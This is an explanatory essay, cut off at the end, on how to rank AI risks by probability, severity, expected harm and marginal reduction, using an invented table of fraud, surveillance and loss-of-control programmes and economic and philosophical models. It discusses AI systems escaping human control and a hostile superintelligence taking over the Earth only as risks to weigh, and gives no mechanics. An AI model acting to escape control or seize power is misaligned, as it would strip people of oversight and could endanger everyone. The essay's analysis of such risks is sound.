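# Weighing Severity, Likelihood, Incentives and Path Dependence in Prioritising AI Risks

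## Why likelihood and severity can rank AI risks differently

Criminals already use artificial intelligence (AI) to impersonate people and steal from them, and governments and companies use it to watch people. Some researchers warn that future systems could escape human control, which might lead to human extinction. Prioritising these very different risks means deciding which should get money, staff and political attention first. That decision depends on ethics and decision theory as much as on facts about the technology.

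A public body that can fund only one programme may have to choose between reducing a harm that happens constantly and does moderate damage, and reducing one that will probably never happen but would be catastrophic if it did. Even if two officials agree on all the facts, one who ranks by likelihood will put the frequent harm first, while one who ranks by severity will put the catastrophe first.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is a research review backed by more than 30 nations and international organisations. In passages quoted by ASIS, an association of security professionals, it says that general-purpose AI is "already causing real-world harm" and that further advances may bring risks that have not yet appeared. The evidence is much better for current harms than for these future risks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates the evidence for AI-enabled cyberattacks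 and fraud as strong. For loss of control, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes risk assessment as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

### Severity, probability and expected harm

People can rank AI risks differently because they mean different things by "risk". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Risk* (2007) distinguishes five common technical uses, including the unwanted event itself, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by some measure of its severity. If one speaker calls fraud the bigger risk, meaning it is more probable, and another calls loss of control the bigger risk, meaning it is worse, both can be right. The European Union's AI Act, in the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as the "combination" of the probability of harm and its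 severity, but does not specify how to combine them.

Severity, or magnitude, is how bad the harm would be if it happened. Expected harm is the severity of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes:

expected harm = (p₁ × s₁) + (p₂ × s₂) + …

where each p is a probability and each s the severity that goes with it. A chance of 1 in 1,000 that one person dies comes to 0.001 expected deaths. A chance of 1 in 100,000 that fifty people die comes to 0.0005, half as much, though a cautious person might well think it the worse of the two. The result is an average over what might happen. No accident kills 0.0005 people. According to *Risk*, this use of the word entered risk analysis with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, and many disciplines now treat it as the standard technical meaning.

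A funder also needs to estimate the marginal reduction, which is the expected harm that one more unit of effort would prevent. Funding work on a huge risk that nobody knows how to reduce would prevent very little harm, while funding a cheap remedy for a modest risk may prevent a lot. A ranking of risks by size is therefore not enough to decide which work to fund.

### Small, uncertain and distant

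People who dismiss a risk as speculative may mean that its probability is small, that nobody knows its probability, or that it is far in the future. These are separate claims. A probability can be tiny but precisely known, such as the chance of about one in a million that a fair coin lands heads twenty times in a row. A probability can also be uncertain without being small, as when a forecaster puts the chance of rain tomorrow somewhere between 0.1 and 0.4. And an event can be distant but almost certain, such as the death by 2150 of everyone who is now over thirty.

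*Risk* illustrates the difference between known and uncertain probabilities with machine parts. Engineers can treat a part's failure rate as known if they have long, well-documented experience with it. For a new type of part, they have only experts' estimates, which need continual updating. Loss of control is closer to the new part, but its likelihood is even harder to estimate because no one has observed a case. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines it as a situation in which advanced AI systems operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that capabilities that could undermine control have improved in tests, but that there is still too little evidence to determine whether and how they would scale into a risk of losing control. Experts' views on the likelihood vary widely,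 according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

Decision theorists use the term "deep uncertainty" when informed people cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that should produce them. Such disagreement does not imply that the probability is low. Someone who hears "we do not know how likely this is" and writes down "negligible" has made an estimate, just as someone who writes down "50%" has. A speculative scenario here means a harm, whether likely or unlikely, that has no close precedent and whose probability rests mainly on argument, models or judgement.

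Dates cause similar confusion. Writers on AI long divided its risks into "near-term" and "long-term", but Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, proposes dropping the terms. He recounts that the most ambitious forecast of 2020 put the median arrival of transformative AI three decades away, and that by 2024 many estimates had shrunk to single-digit years. Those estimates could be badly wrong, but it is odd to call a risk "long-term" when the people worried about it expect it this decade. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary* that "near-term" is no better, because bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future. A distant date does matter to a planner, who may have time to wait and learn, but it does not change the risk's probability.

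### The running example

The table below lists three risks for the public body to consider. All the numbers are invented and serve only to give different ranking methods the same inputs.

| Risk | Probability | Harm if it happens (premature deaths) | Share of expected harm that its own programme removes | Share that compulsory outside audits remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI fraud | 95% | 10,000 | 10% (fraud programme) | 2% |
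| Entrenched automated surveillance | 20% | 500,000 | 5% (surveillance programme) | 2% |
| Loss of control over AI | 1% | 8 billion | 0.01% (loss-of-control programme) | 0.005% |

The body has the budget for one of four programmes, which all cost the same. Three of them each address a single risk. The fourth, the audit programme, would force AI developers to admit outside inspectors and would slightly reduce all three risks. A programme can achieve its percentage reduction by making the harm less likely, less severe, or both.

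For simplicity, each harm either happens at the size shown or does not happen at all, whereas the amount of real fraud varies from year to year. The three probabilities cover the same period. The loss-of-control row assumes the extreme case, in which losing control kills everyone now alive, although the definition above does not mention deaths. The figure of 8 billion leaves out everyone who would otherwise have been born later. That omission is large, because many of the people most worried about this risk are worried about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects, and the loss of those future people is much of what concerns them.

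Read down the table, probability falls and severity rises. Sorting by either column alone therefore gives exactly the reverse of sorting by the other.

### What a count of deaths leaves out

The table counts harm in premature deaths, which is convenient but fairly crude for two of the rows. Fraud mostly takes money, so putting 10,000 in its row requires deciding how many emptied savings accounts are as bad as one death, and the table does not show the conversion rate. It also does not show who lost the money, although a sum that one household would barely miss could ruin someone's old age in another. Nor does it show what happens to a family that can no longer trust a relative's voice on the phone.

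Lost liberty is even harder to convert into deaths. A person under permanent automated surveillance may live to ninety but lose the freedom to speak, to organise, or to be left alone. Converting that loss into deaths implies that saving some number of lives would make up for it. Many people would accept that at some rate, but others would reject the conversion whatever the rate.

Economists and health researchers have tried to build better common units. The quality-adjusted life year counts years of life weighted by health, so a death at twenty usually counts for more than a death at eighty-five, whereas a simple count of deaths treats them as equal. Risk-benefit analysis converts every harm into money. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* reports the longstanding objection that both methods rest on controversial value assumptions. Lawmakers have sometimes declined to convert harms into a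 common unit. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", as the European Commission sets it out, lists death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept*, a research project on the Act with Carnegie Mellon University as a partner, starts from the problem that the word "risk" implies quantities, but risks to fundamental rights call for a qualitative judgement.

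Even with better units, likelihood and severity would leave out some moral differences between risks. *Risk* compares a person who throws a brick from a high building at somebody below with a person who throws one without checking whether anybody is there. The moral difference between them is not obviously a difference in probability. AI risks also differ in intent. Fraudsters mean to rob their victims, and a government that installs surveillance means to watch its citizens, whereas an AI system might escape control although nobody wanted it to. It also matters morally whether people consented to a risk and whether they share in the benefits, and likelihood and severity don't measure either of these.

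The argument for keeping the common unit anyway is that the body cannot avoid the comparison. When it funds one programme and turns down three, it has weighed fraud, liberty and survival against one another, even if it wrote nothing down. A stated number at least lets critics dispute the weighting, for example by changing the 10,000 to 100,000 and checking whether the choice changes.

### The positions, and the two camps

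People who accept every figure in the table can still disagree about how to act on them. On the expected-harm view, the body should fund whatever prevents the most expected harm for its money. Advocates of small-probability discounting treat probabilities below some threshold as zero, partly to escape fanaticism, the view that any sure good is worse than an arbitrarily small chance of some large enough good. Others give priority to present harms, those that are already happening and documented. Under maximin, the body should choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Another view gives extra weight to structural incentives, the rewards and pressures in a market, institution or rivalry that push whoever holds a position in it to act in a certain way. A further view gives weight to path dependence, the tendency of early choices to make some later choices easier and others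 harder or impossible. The extreme case is lock-in, when a state of affairs can no longer practically be changed. People who hold this view place a high value on option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of failures in autonomous AI agents, calls in its ethics statement for considering incentives and path dependence alongside likelihood and worst-case magnitude.

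Public debate has tended to reduce all this to a dispute between two camps, "AI ethics" and "AI safety". The two do have different origins, which Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. Safety research grew out of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's work on existential risk, became more technical with the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and drew heavily on effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good. Ethics research came from critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science, and focused on fairness, accountability and transparency in systems already in use.

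Outsiders could easily miss the split. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström quotes, said in November 2022 that only months earlier he had thought the two names were more or less synonymous, and had since learned that the communities "despise each other". The quarrel became much more public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Over 30,000 people signed it, but other researchers working on the harms of AI criticised it sharply. According to Bristow and colleagues, these critics thought the letter gave too much attention to speculative risks and disregarded harms the industry was already causing.

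Much of the anger is about attention and money, and rests on the assumption, which may be false, that any gain for one camp is a loss for the other. Häggström, who places himself mostly on the safety side, cites two preliminary studies from 2023. One found that attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially in the months after the safety letters. In the other, an experiment, people who had first read about safety concerns became more supportive of work on ethics problems. Interest in all AI topics was rising that year, so the first study does little to show that the letters caused the increase, and Häggström does not claim that either study settles the matter.

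To measure how separate the camps are in practice, Roytburg and Miller labelled 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 by their safety and ethics keywords, and mapped who wrote with whom. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. But among authors with at least two papers in the set, 51% counted as mixed, with keywords from both lists. The two figures seem to conflict, and the mixed label is broad, since a single ethics term in a safety researcher's papers is enough to qualify. Most likely, many researchers touch both subjects while the specialists on each side seldom write together.

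Despite their quarrel, the camps also share some worries. Bristow and colleagues list competitive pressure, weak accountability and design flaws that will be harder to reverse later, and they stress that members of each camp disagree with one another. Entrenched surveillance, the middle row of the table, fits neither camp's stereotype because it grows out of systems already in use, but its worst form lies in the future.

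People who rank AI risks differently may disagree about how likely and severe the risks are, or about how to weigh those estimates. Bristow and colleagues describe both kinds of disagreement. The safety side generally thinks uncontrollable AI is a real prospect and reasons in broadly utilitarian terms, while the ethics side thinks the prospect is negligible and prioritises people who already carry the heaviest burdens. For existential risk, there is some evidence that differences in the estimates matter more than differences in how people weigh them. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used a group of language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes. For example, Yann LeCun, an optimist,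 and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree on what current systems can do, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether humanity could recover from a failure. The sample is narrow because it comes from one podcast that favours technologists, and optimists are not the same group as AI ethicists. The same method found that values and definitions accounted for much more of the disagreement about AI companions.

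## Ranking risks by expected harm

On the expected-harm view, the public body should fund the programme that is expected to prevent the most deaths. In the running example, that is the loss-of-control programme.

| Programme | Expected harm it works on (deaths) | Share it removes | Expected deaths it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 9,500 | 10% | 950 |
| Surveillance | 100,000 | 5% | 5,000 |
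| Loss of control | 80,000,000 | 0.01% | 8,000 |
| Audit | all three | 2%, 2% and 0.005% | 190 + 2,000 + 4,000 = 6,190 |

A 1% chance of 8 billion deaths is 80 million expected deaths, and one ten-thousandth of that is 8,000. The audit programme ranks second because it reduces every risk slightly.

The winner depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. If p is the probability of losing control, the loss-of-control programme prevents

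p × 8 billion × 0.0001 = 800,000 × p

expected deaths. That equals the surveillance programme's 5,000 when p is 0.625%. Below that figure the two programmes change places, and the body should fund the work on surveillance. (The audit programme does not come first at any value of p.) Two officials who put the chance at 1% and 0.5% would probably both call loss of control unlikely, yet they would spend the budget differently.

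### Reasons for multiplying

Multiplying likelihood by severity works well over a long run of decisions, and a public body makes thousands of them. For example, a health ministry might face 1,000 choices, each between saving 5 people for certain and taking a 10% chance of saving 100. Always playing safe would save 5,000 people. Always gambling would save about 10,000, and if the gambles are independent, the chance of saving fewer than 5,000 is well under one in a million. The ministry would therefore save about 5,000 more people by gambling, even though playing safe may feel more responsible each time.

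Multiplying likelihood by severity also keeps a body's decisions consistent. If its transport office pays $20 million for each expected death it prevents, while its AI office turns down work that would prevent one for $2 million, moving money from transport to AI would prevent ten times as many expected deaths at the same cost. To avoid this waste, the body has to put the same price on an expected death wherever it occurs, which means multiplying likelihood by severity for every risk.

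The moral argument for multiplying is that it gives each person equal weight, because expected deaths are the sum of everyone's chance of dying. The loss-of-control programme lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1% × 0.01%, or one in a million, for each of 8 billion people. The surveillance programme prevents 5,000 deaths, which is 0.625 in a million per person if spread evenly over the same population. Someone who cared only about her own survival, and did not know which country she lived in, would choose the loss-of-control programme. But people do know where they live, and a dissident in a heavily surveilled state would have good reason to choose differently.

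The argument from repeated decisions is much weaker for extinction, because humanity can go extinct only once and the results cannot average out over many decisions. The arguments from consistency and equal weight do not need repetition, so a defender of multiplying can still use them. But the figure of 8,000 is easy to misread, because the loss-of-control programme has a one-in-a-million chance of saving everyone and will almost certainly save no one. Some people think that alone is a reason to reject the method.

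### Why the largest risk is not always the best one to work on

In the example, loss of control carries 800 times the expected harm of surveillance, but the programme to reduce it prevents only 1.6 times as much harm as the surveillance programme. If it removed 0.005% of the risk instead of 0.01%, it would prevent 4,000 expected deaths and fall behind the surveillance programme, even though the risk would be just as large. The two programmes would prevent equal harm if the share were 0.00625%. The body's estimate therefore depends on two uncertain numbers, the probability of the catastrophe and the effect of the work, and the same percentage error in either changes the estimate equally.

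Effective altruists often estimate the marginal reduction by splitting it into scale, tractability and neglectedness:

harm prevented per extra dollar = (harm prevented ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollars)

The intermediate terms cancel, leaving harm prevented per extra dollar. Scale is the harm that solving the whole problem would prevent. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given proportional increase in effort would solve. Neglectedness matters because an extra $10 million doubles the funding of a $10 million field but adds only 0.1% to that of a $10 billion field. In the running example, the share that a programme removes already reflects both tractability and neglectedness, so an official who gave loss of control extra weight because few others fund it would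 count its neglect twice.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, cite some evidence of neglect. They report estimates that about 400 people worldwide were working in 2022 on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems' goals compatible with human wellbeing. Around $50 million went towards reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020, while billions went into making AI more capable. These figures are old, and they say the number of people has surely risen. Neglect is also ambiguous evidence, because funders may have overlooked a field or may have looked at it and found nothing worth funding.

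### Counting only people now alive

One can argue for spending heavily on extinction risk without appealing to unborn generations. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that the cost-benefit analysis governments already use would justify much more spending on preventing catastrophes, including AI disasters. This analysis uses the value of a statistical life, the amount a group of people would together pay to prevent one expected death among them. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, the value is $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use.

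The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies that value to AI. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's economic output per American (about $85,000). A sum this large can be reasonable because it protects the decades of life a person has left. Jones compares it with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He grants that nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount.

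At $10 million a life, the 8,000 deaths in the running example are valued at $80 billion and the fraud programme's 950 at $9.5 billion. The $10 million is an American figure, which is generous when applied to the whole world. But if each programme cost less than $9.5 billion, all four would pass the test, and the body could argue for a bigger budget as well as for a ranking.

Even if people are willing to pay $100,000 for safety, spending that much is wise only if it reduces the risk enough. Jones builds a model in which people choose how much of their income to spend on safety over ten years, after which the extinction risk either materialises or passes. With no spending, the risk is 1%. Spending can at most halve it, and spending an entire year's output would achieve half of that maximum reduction. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year and gives future generations no weight. The best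 choice in this baseline is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

Halving the initial risk lowers the best share to 8.3%, and assuming that money could remove only a fifth of the risk lowers it to 5.9%. Giving weight to one future generation the size of the present one raises the best share to 29.5%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges, including an extinction risk anywhere from 0 to 2%. The best share averaged 8.1% across the simulations. It was at least 1% in about 65% of them and zero in 33%.

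The runs with zero spending show why the marginal reduction matters. In Jones's model, it is best to spend nothing when, approximately,

e × T × W < 1

Here e is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's output would remove, T is the number of years available, and W is the value of the lives threatened by the removable risk, measured in years of output. In the baseline, 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If money could remove only a tenth of the total risk instead of half, W would fall to 0.12 and the product to 0.6. It would then be best to spend nothing on reducing the risk, even though humanity would still face a 1% chance of extinction.

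Jones has no data on how well safety spending works, so he lets e range from 0 to 0.99. The 8.1% average depends heavily on ranges like this one, and he told Gilson (2026) that he could not say exactly what the right number is. But his model gives good support to the more modest claim that a risk near 1% justifies large spending if the spending is even moderately effective.

Growiec and Prettner ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner should accept in return for faster growth. They consider "transformative AI", which could do every economically valuable task better than people. In their model, consumption grows at 1.75% a year if AI does not take over major decisions. A takeover by a well-aligned system raises that to 30% in their main case, but a takeover by a misaligned one causes extinction. The planner counts the welfare of future people as well as those now alive, over an endless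 future, but discounts it at 3% a year in the main case. At that rate, a year of life a century from now counts for only about 5% as much as a year of life today.

The answer depends mostly on how quickly people tire of extra consumption. Growiec and Prettner give consumption C the utility

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

where a higher θ means greater aversion to risk. If θ is above 1, utility has a ceiling of 1/(θ − 1), so at θ = 1.5 no amount of wealth can bring more than 2 units. Explosive growth adds little for people already well on the way to that ceiling, while extinction takes away everything they have. The planner then accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. At θ = 1, utility becomes logarithmic and has no ceiling, and the planner accepts about 45%. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1 because most estimates from individual behaviour point that way, but they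 warn that nobody knows how well such estimates describe humanity's attitude to its own extinction. A change in one debatable parameter has moved the acceptable risk by a factor of about 160.

Even at θ = 1, Growiec and Prettner's planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They conclude that the world is drastically underinvesting in safety. That conclusion needs another premise, because the 87.5% is what the planner would pay for complete safety, which no one can buy. How much to spend also depends on how much safety the money would buy, which Jones accounts for.

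### Counting future generations

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody. He thought the second would be many times worse, because it would also prevent all the lives that could have followed. Nick Bostrom (2013) and Toby Ord (2020) concluded that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than work on problems such as poverty or global health. This is the best-known argument for longtermism, roughly the view that the best thing people can do today is to benefit the far future.

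To apply this argument to the running example, suppose that 1,000 people would live in the future for each person alive now, and that preventing their lives is as bad as killing them, which many people would dispute. Loss of control would then mean the loss of about 8 trillion lives. The programme to reduce that risk would prevent about 8 million expected losses instead of 8,000, and the probability of loss of control would have to fall below roughly 0.0006% before surveillance ranked first. Assuming a longer future would push that threshold towards zero.

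Shulman and Thornley object that if the future outweighs everything else, people should reduce existential risk even at extreme personal sacrifice, and that no democratic government could base its policy on that. They recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis partly for this reason.

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the Vanderbilt philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future people count fully and that expected value is the right guide. He argues that, even so, the more dangerous the world is, the harder it is to defend the claim that making it safer has astronomical value. This is awkward for longtermists like Ord, who puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.

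Thorstad starts from a simple model that he credits to Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same extinction risk, r, and nothing after extinction has any value. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, this century and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

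If r is 20%, the whole future is worth only four centuries. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose a programme removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged. The risk falls from r to (1 − f)r, so the chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which add up to v/r. The programme is therefore worth

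(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v

and r has disappeared. Halving a 20% risk is worth half a century, and so is halving a 2% risk. A higher risk gives the programme more danger to remove, but it also shortens the future that the programme protects, and the two effects cancel exactly. Even a programme that removed all of this century's risk would add only one century's worth of value.

If programmes reduce risk by a fixed number of percentage points instead of a fixed fraction, they are worth less the higher we estimate the risk to be. Taking one point off a 20% risk is worth 0.05v, compared with 0.5v for a 2% risk.

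Thorstad also tries more generous assumptions. If each century's value grows with the square of time, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 4.5v when r is 20% and almost 50,000v when r is 0.2%. Safety work can then be astronomically valuable, but only if the world is already fairly safe. If value does not grow but the programme lowers the risk by a tenth in every future century, it is worth about 0.56v when r is 20%.

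These results weaken the longtermist argument, but counting future people still makes a large difference. Suppose that the total extinction risk is 20% a century, the population stays at 8 billion, and the average person has 40 years left to live. Surviving this century is then worth v/r, or five centuries of human life, compared with the 40 years that the living stand to lose. Counting the future multiplies the value of the loss-of-control programme by 500/40, or 12.5, and lowers its break-even probability from 0.625% to 0.05%. That would settle the choice for many officials, though the multiplier is far smaller than the 1,000 assumed above.

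### If the danger is temporary

Longtermists can reply that the risk will not stay constant. Thorstad quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan, who described a "time of perils" in which a civilisation gains the power to destroy itself before it learns to control that power. If humanity survives such a period, extinction risk might fall very low, and surviving the present century could make an enormous future possible.

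To model this, Thorstad assumes that the dangerous period lasts N centuries with risk r in each, after which the risk falls to q. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − q)/q

The part before the plus sign is the gain within the dangerous period, which can never exceed v. The rest is the gain from reaching safety. The programme raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r, but humanity must then survive the other N − 1 dangerous centuries to reach a future worth v(1 − q)/q. The table shows the results for removing a tenth of a 20% risk.

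| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The reply works only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low and stays low for an extremely long time. At a risk of 0.1% a century, humanity would last about 100,000 years on average, so a few centuries of wise institutions would not be enough.

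Thorstad examines several reasons for expecting such a drop and finds none convincing. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they do not explain how this would lower the risk by the factor of hundreds or thousands that the reply depends on. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues from an economic model that richer societies will spend more on safety. But the danger in his model comes from consumption, while most pessimists worry more about dangers from technology. The model also assumes that societies allocate resources optimally. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts natural risks at only about 1 in 10,000 a century. A hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth would be unlikely to leave a colony on Mars alone.

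Thorstad leaves out the possibility that matters most for AI, which is Bostrom's suggestion that advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage the remaining risks. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, develops this point by treating AI as a transition risk, which humanity faces once, whereas the danger from nuclear weapons continues for as long as the weapons exist. If superintelligence proves impossible, or if people survive its arrival, most of the danger from it may be over. That seems right about AI alone, but the other risks would remain unless AI removed them too. An authority powerful enough to remove them permanently would be a lock-in with its own dangers.

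The reply also points out that nobody knows the true rate of extinction. At 0.1% a year, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting another 10,000 years. Someone who thinks a rate of 0.01% is equally plausible must average the two chances of survival, which gives about 18%. Nearly all of that 18% comes from the lower rate, because humanity is far more likely to survive that long if the risk is low.

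Longtermists therefore do not have to show that the time of perils is even probable. At a 5% chance, the most favourable case in the table, worth 160v, contributes 8v on its own, against 0.1v if the danger never ends. Thorstad's finding that the arguments are inconclusive is not enough to defeat this. But the 5% also needs defending, because it is the chance that the period of danger is short, the risk falls steeply and the safety lasts, and all three must hold. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests 5 or 10% for the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, and when a reader asked why, its author called the figure a subjective judgement. At a chance of 1 in 10,000, the same case contributes only 0.016v. A longtermist could restore the astronomical value by imagining a still longer future, but the argument would then depend on multiplying a tiny probability by an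 almost unlimited value.

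## Ignoring very small probabilities, and the objections to doing so

An argument that multiplies a tiny probability by an almost unlimited value can justify nearly anything. The best-known illustration is Pascal's mugging, which Nick Bostrom published in 2009, drawing on informal discussions by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. In the version retold in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022), a stranger asks Pascal for ten livres and promises to use magic to give him a thousand quadrillion extra happy days in the Seventh Dimension. Pascal thinks the man is almost certainly lying. But if he gives the promise any chance of being true and puts no limit on how good an outcome can be, the stranger can raise the offer until paying has the higher expected value.

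Pascal could refuse by giving the promise a probability of exactly zero. But someone who updates beliefs by the usual rules of probability can never raise a probability of zero, whatever evidence they later see. Even if the stranger took him on a tour of the Seventh Dimension, Pascal would still have to treat the promise as impossible.

Kosonen also describes a later version, by Balfour, that is closer to AI risk. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a disease that will make the Earth uninhabitable. The stranger says the brewery that makes the pub's ale also develops vaccines and needs another £2 for its electricity bill, so Pascal can save humanity by buying him a pint. If the whole human future is at stake, spending the £2 might be worthwhile even if the story is very unlikely to be true.

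Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, gives the formal definition of the view that leads Pascal to pay. Fanaticism holds that for any probability ε above zero, however tiny, and any finite value v, there is a finite value V so large that

V with probability ε, and nothing otherwise, is better than v for certain.

Anyone who ranks options by expected value and puts no limit on value is a fanatic in this sense, because any V greater than v/ε is large enough. For example, they would prefer a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving slightly more than a trillion lives to saving one life for certain. Work on AI risk mostly aims to avoid losses, and Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, calls the corresponding view about losses negative fanaticism. On that view, for any sure loss and any probability above zero, however small, there is some larger loss so bad that it is better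 to accept the sure loss than to run that chance of the larger one.

### The case for a threshold

The obvious remedy is small-probability discounting, which means ignoring any probability below some threshold. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested it in a 1714 letter to solve a puzzle now called the St Petersburg game. A player flips a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible prize adds $1 to the expected winnings, so the total is infinite, although hardly anyone would pay much to play. If the player ignores every run longer than fifty flips, the expected winnings are only $50.

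Supporters of this idea have disagreed about where to put the threshold. Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because that was the chance of a 56-year-old man dying within a day, which he thought reasonable people ignore. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chances of dying within 24 hours, which he thought would worry nobody. Bradley Monton, who defended the idea in 2019, holds that each person may choose a threshold, within reason. His own is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, which is roughly the chance of tossing fifty tails in a row and 200 billion times lower than Buffon's threshold.

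Intuition is probably the strongest reason for having a threshold at all. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, imagines a choice between a hundred years of happy life and a gamble with a one in 10^100 chance of an even better life and instant death otherwise. He expects most people to take the hundred years, however good the better life is. Wilkinson distrusts such intuitions and cites experiments on how badly people handle small probabilities. Many respondents thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk, and in another study people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. The running example puts the probability of losing control of AI at 1%, so an official with the same habits would ignore it without holding any theory about thresholds. But because these experiments tested probabilities of 1%, they don't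 show that people also go wrong about one in 10^100.

Nicholas Smith argues that we may ignore very small probabilities because nobody can calculate with unlimited precision. Everyone agrees that we may ignore outcomes with probability zero, and a usable version of that rule has to allow a margin of error, so we may also ignore outcomes whose probability is just above zero. Wilkinson replies that the new rule needs a margin of error too, which would let us ignore probabilities up to twice the margin, then three times, and eventually all of them. This objection seems right against a fixed threshold, but Smith favours one that varies with the choice. When a choice has finitely many outcomes, his threshold lies below the probability of the least likely one, so it would never let us ignore loss of control if that were among them.

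Monton argues that maximising expected value works well over a long enough series of decisions, but people live only once, and one life is too short for one-in-a-trillion gambles to average out. Wilkinson replies that morality concerns how the whole world goes, and that so many people are making decisions that even extreme long shots will succeed somewhere. His reply works less well for extinction, because everyone survives or dies together and the results cannot average out.

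Kosonen points out that simple thresholds also have a technical fault, because whether an outcome falls below the threshold depends on how finely we describe it. Extinction by asteroid within a century can be divided into outcomes as specific as extinction by asteroid between 1 and 2 p.m. on 4 January 2055, and with short enough intervals any disaster can be pushed below any threshold. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a repair called tail discounting, which gives the same result however finely outcomes are divided. The decision-maker ranks all the outcomes of an option from worst to best and ignores those at each end, up to the threshold probability, except to break ties.

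### The case for a ceiling on value

Pascal could also keep his probabilities as they are and limit the stakes. A bounded utility function sets upper and lower limits on how much any outcome can count in a decision. If the first offer is already close to the upper limit, the stranger gains nothing by adding more happy days. Growiec and Prettner's planner, in the previous section, had such an upper limit whenever θ was above 1. Economists have liked bounded utility partly because it gives the St Petersburg game a finite expected utility. It also avoids the arbitrary cut-off that a probability threshold needs.

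The idea is more plausible for one person's pleasures than for other people's lives. Kosonen observes that, with an upper limit, saving some very large number of lives for certain would be better than almost certainly saving a larger number, no matter how much larger. The lower limit matters more for AI risk, and Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of it because further years of misery do not seem to become less bad as they add up.

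The running example shows how strong the limit would have to be. Suppose the deaths of all 8 billion people count for only as much as C deaths in a smaller disaster. The loss-of-control programme lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million, so it would prevent the equivalent of C/1,000,000 deaths. That is less than the surveillance programme's 5,000 if C is below 5 billion. An official could therefore reject the loss-of-control programme without ignoring any probability if she thought a death in an extinction counted, on average, for less than five-eighths of a death in a smaller disaster. But most people who worry about extinction think it is worse than the sum of the deaths.

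### A chain of good trades

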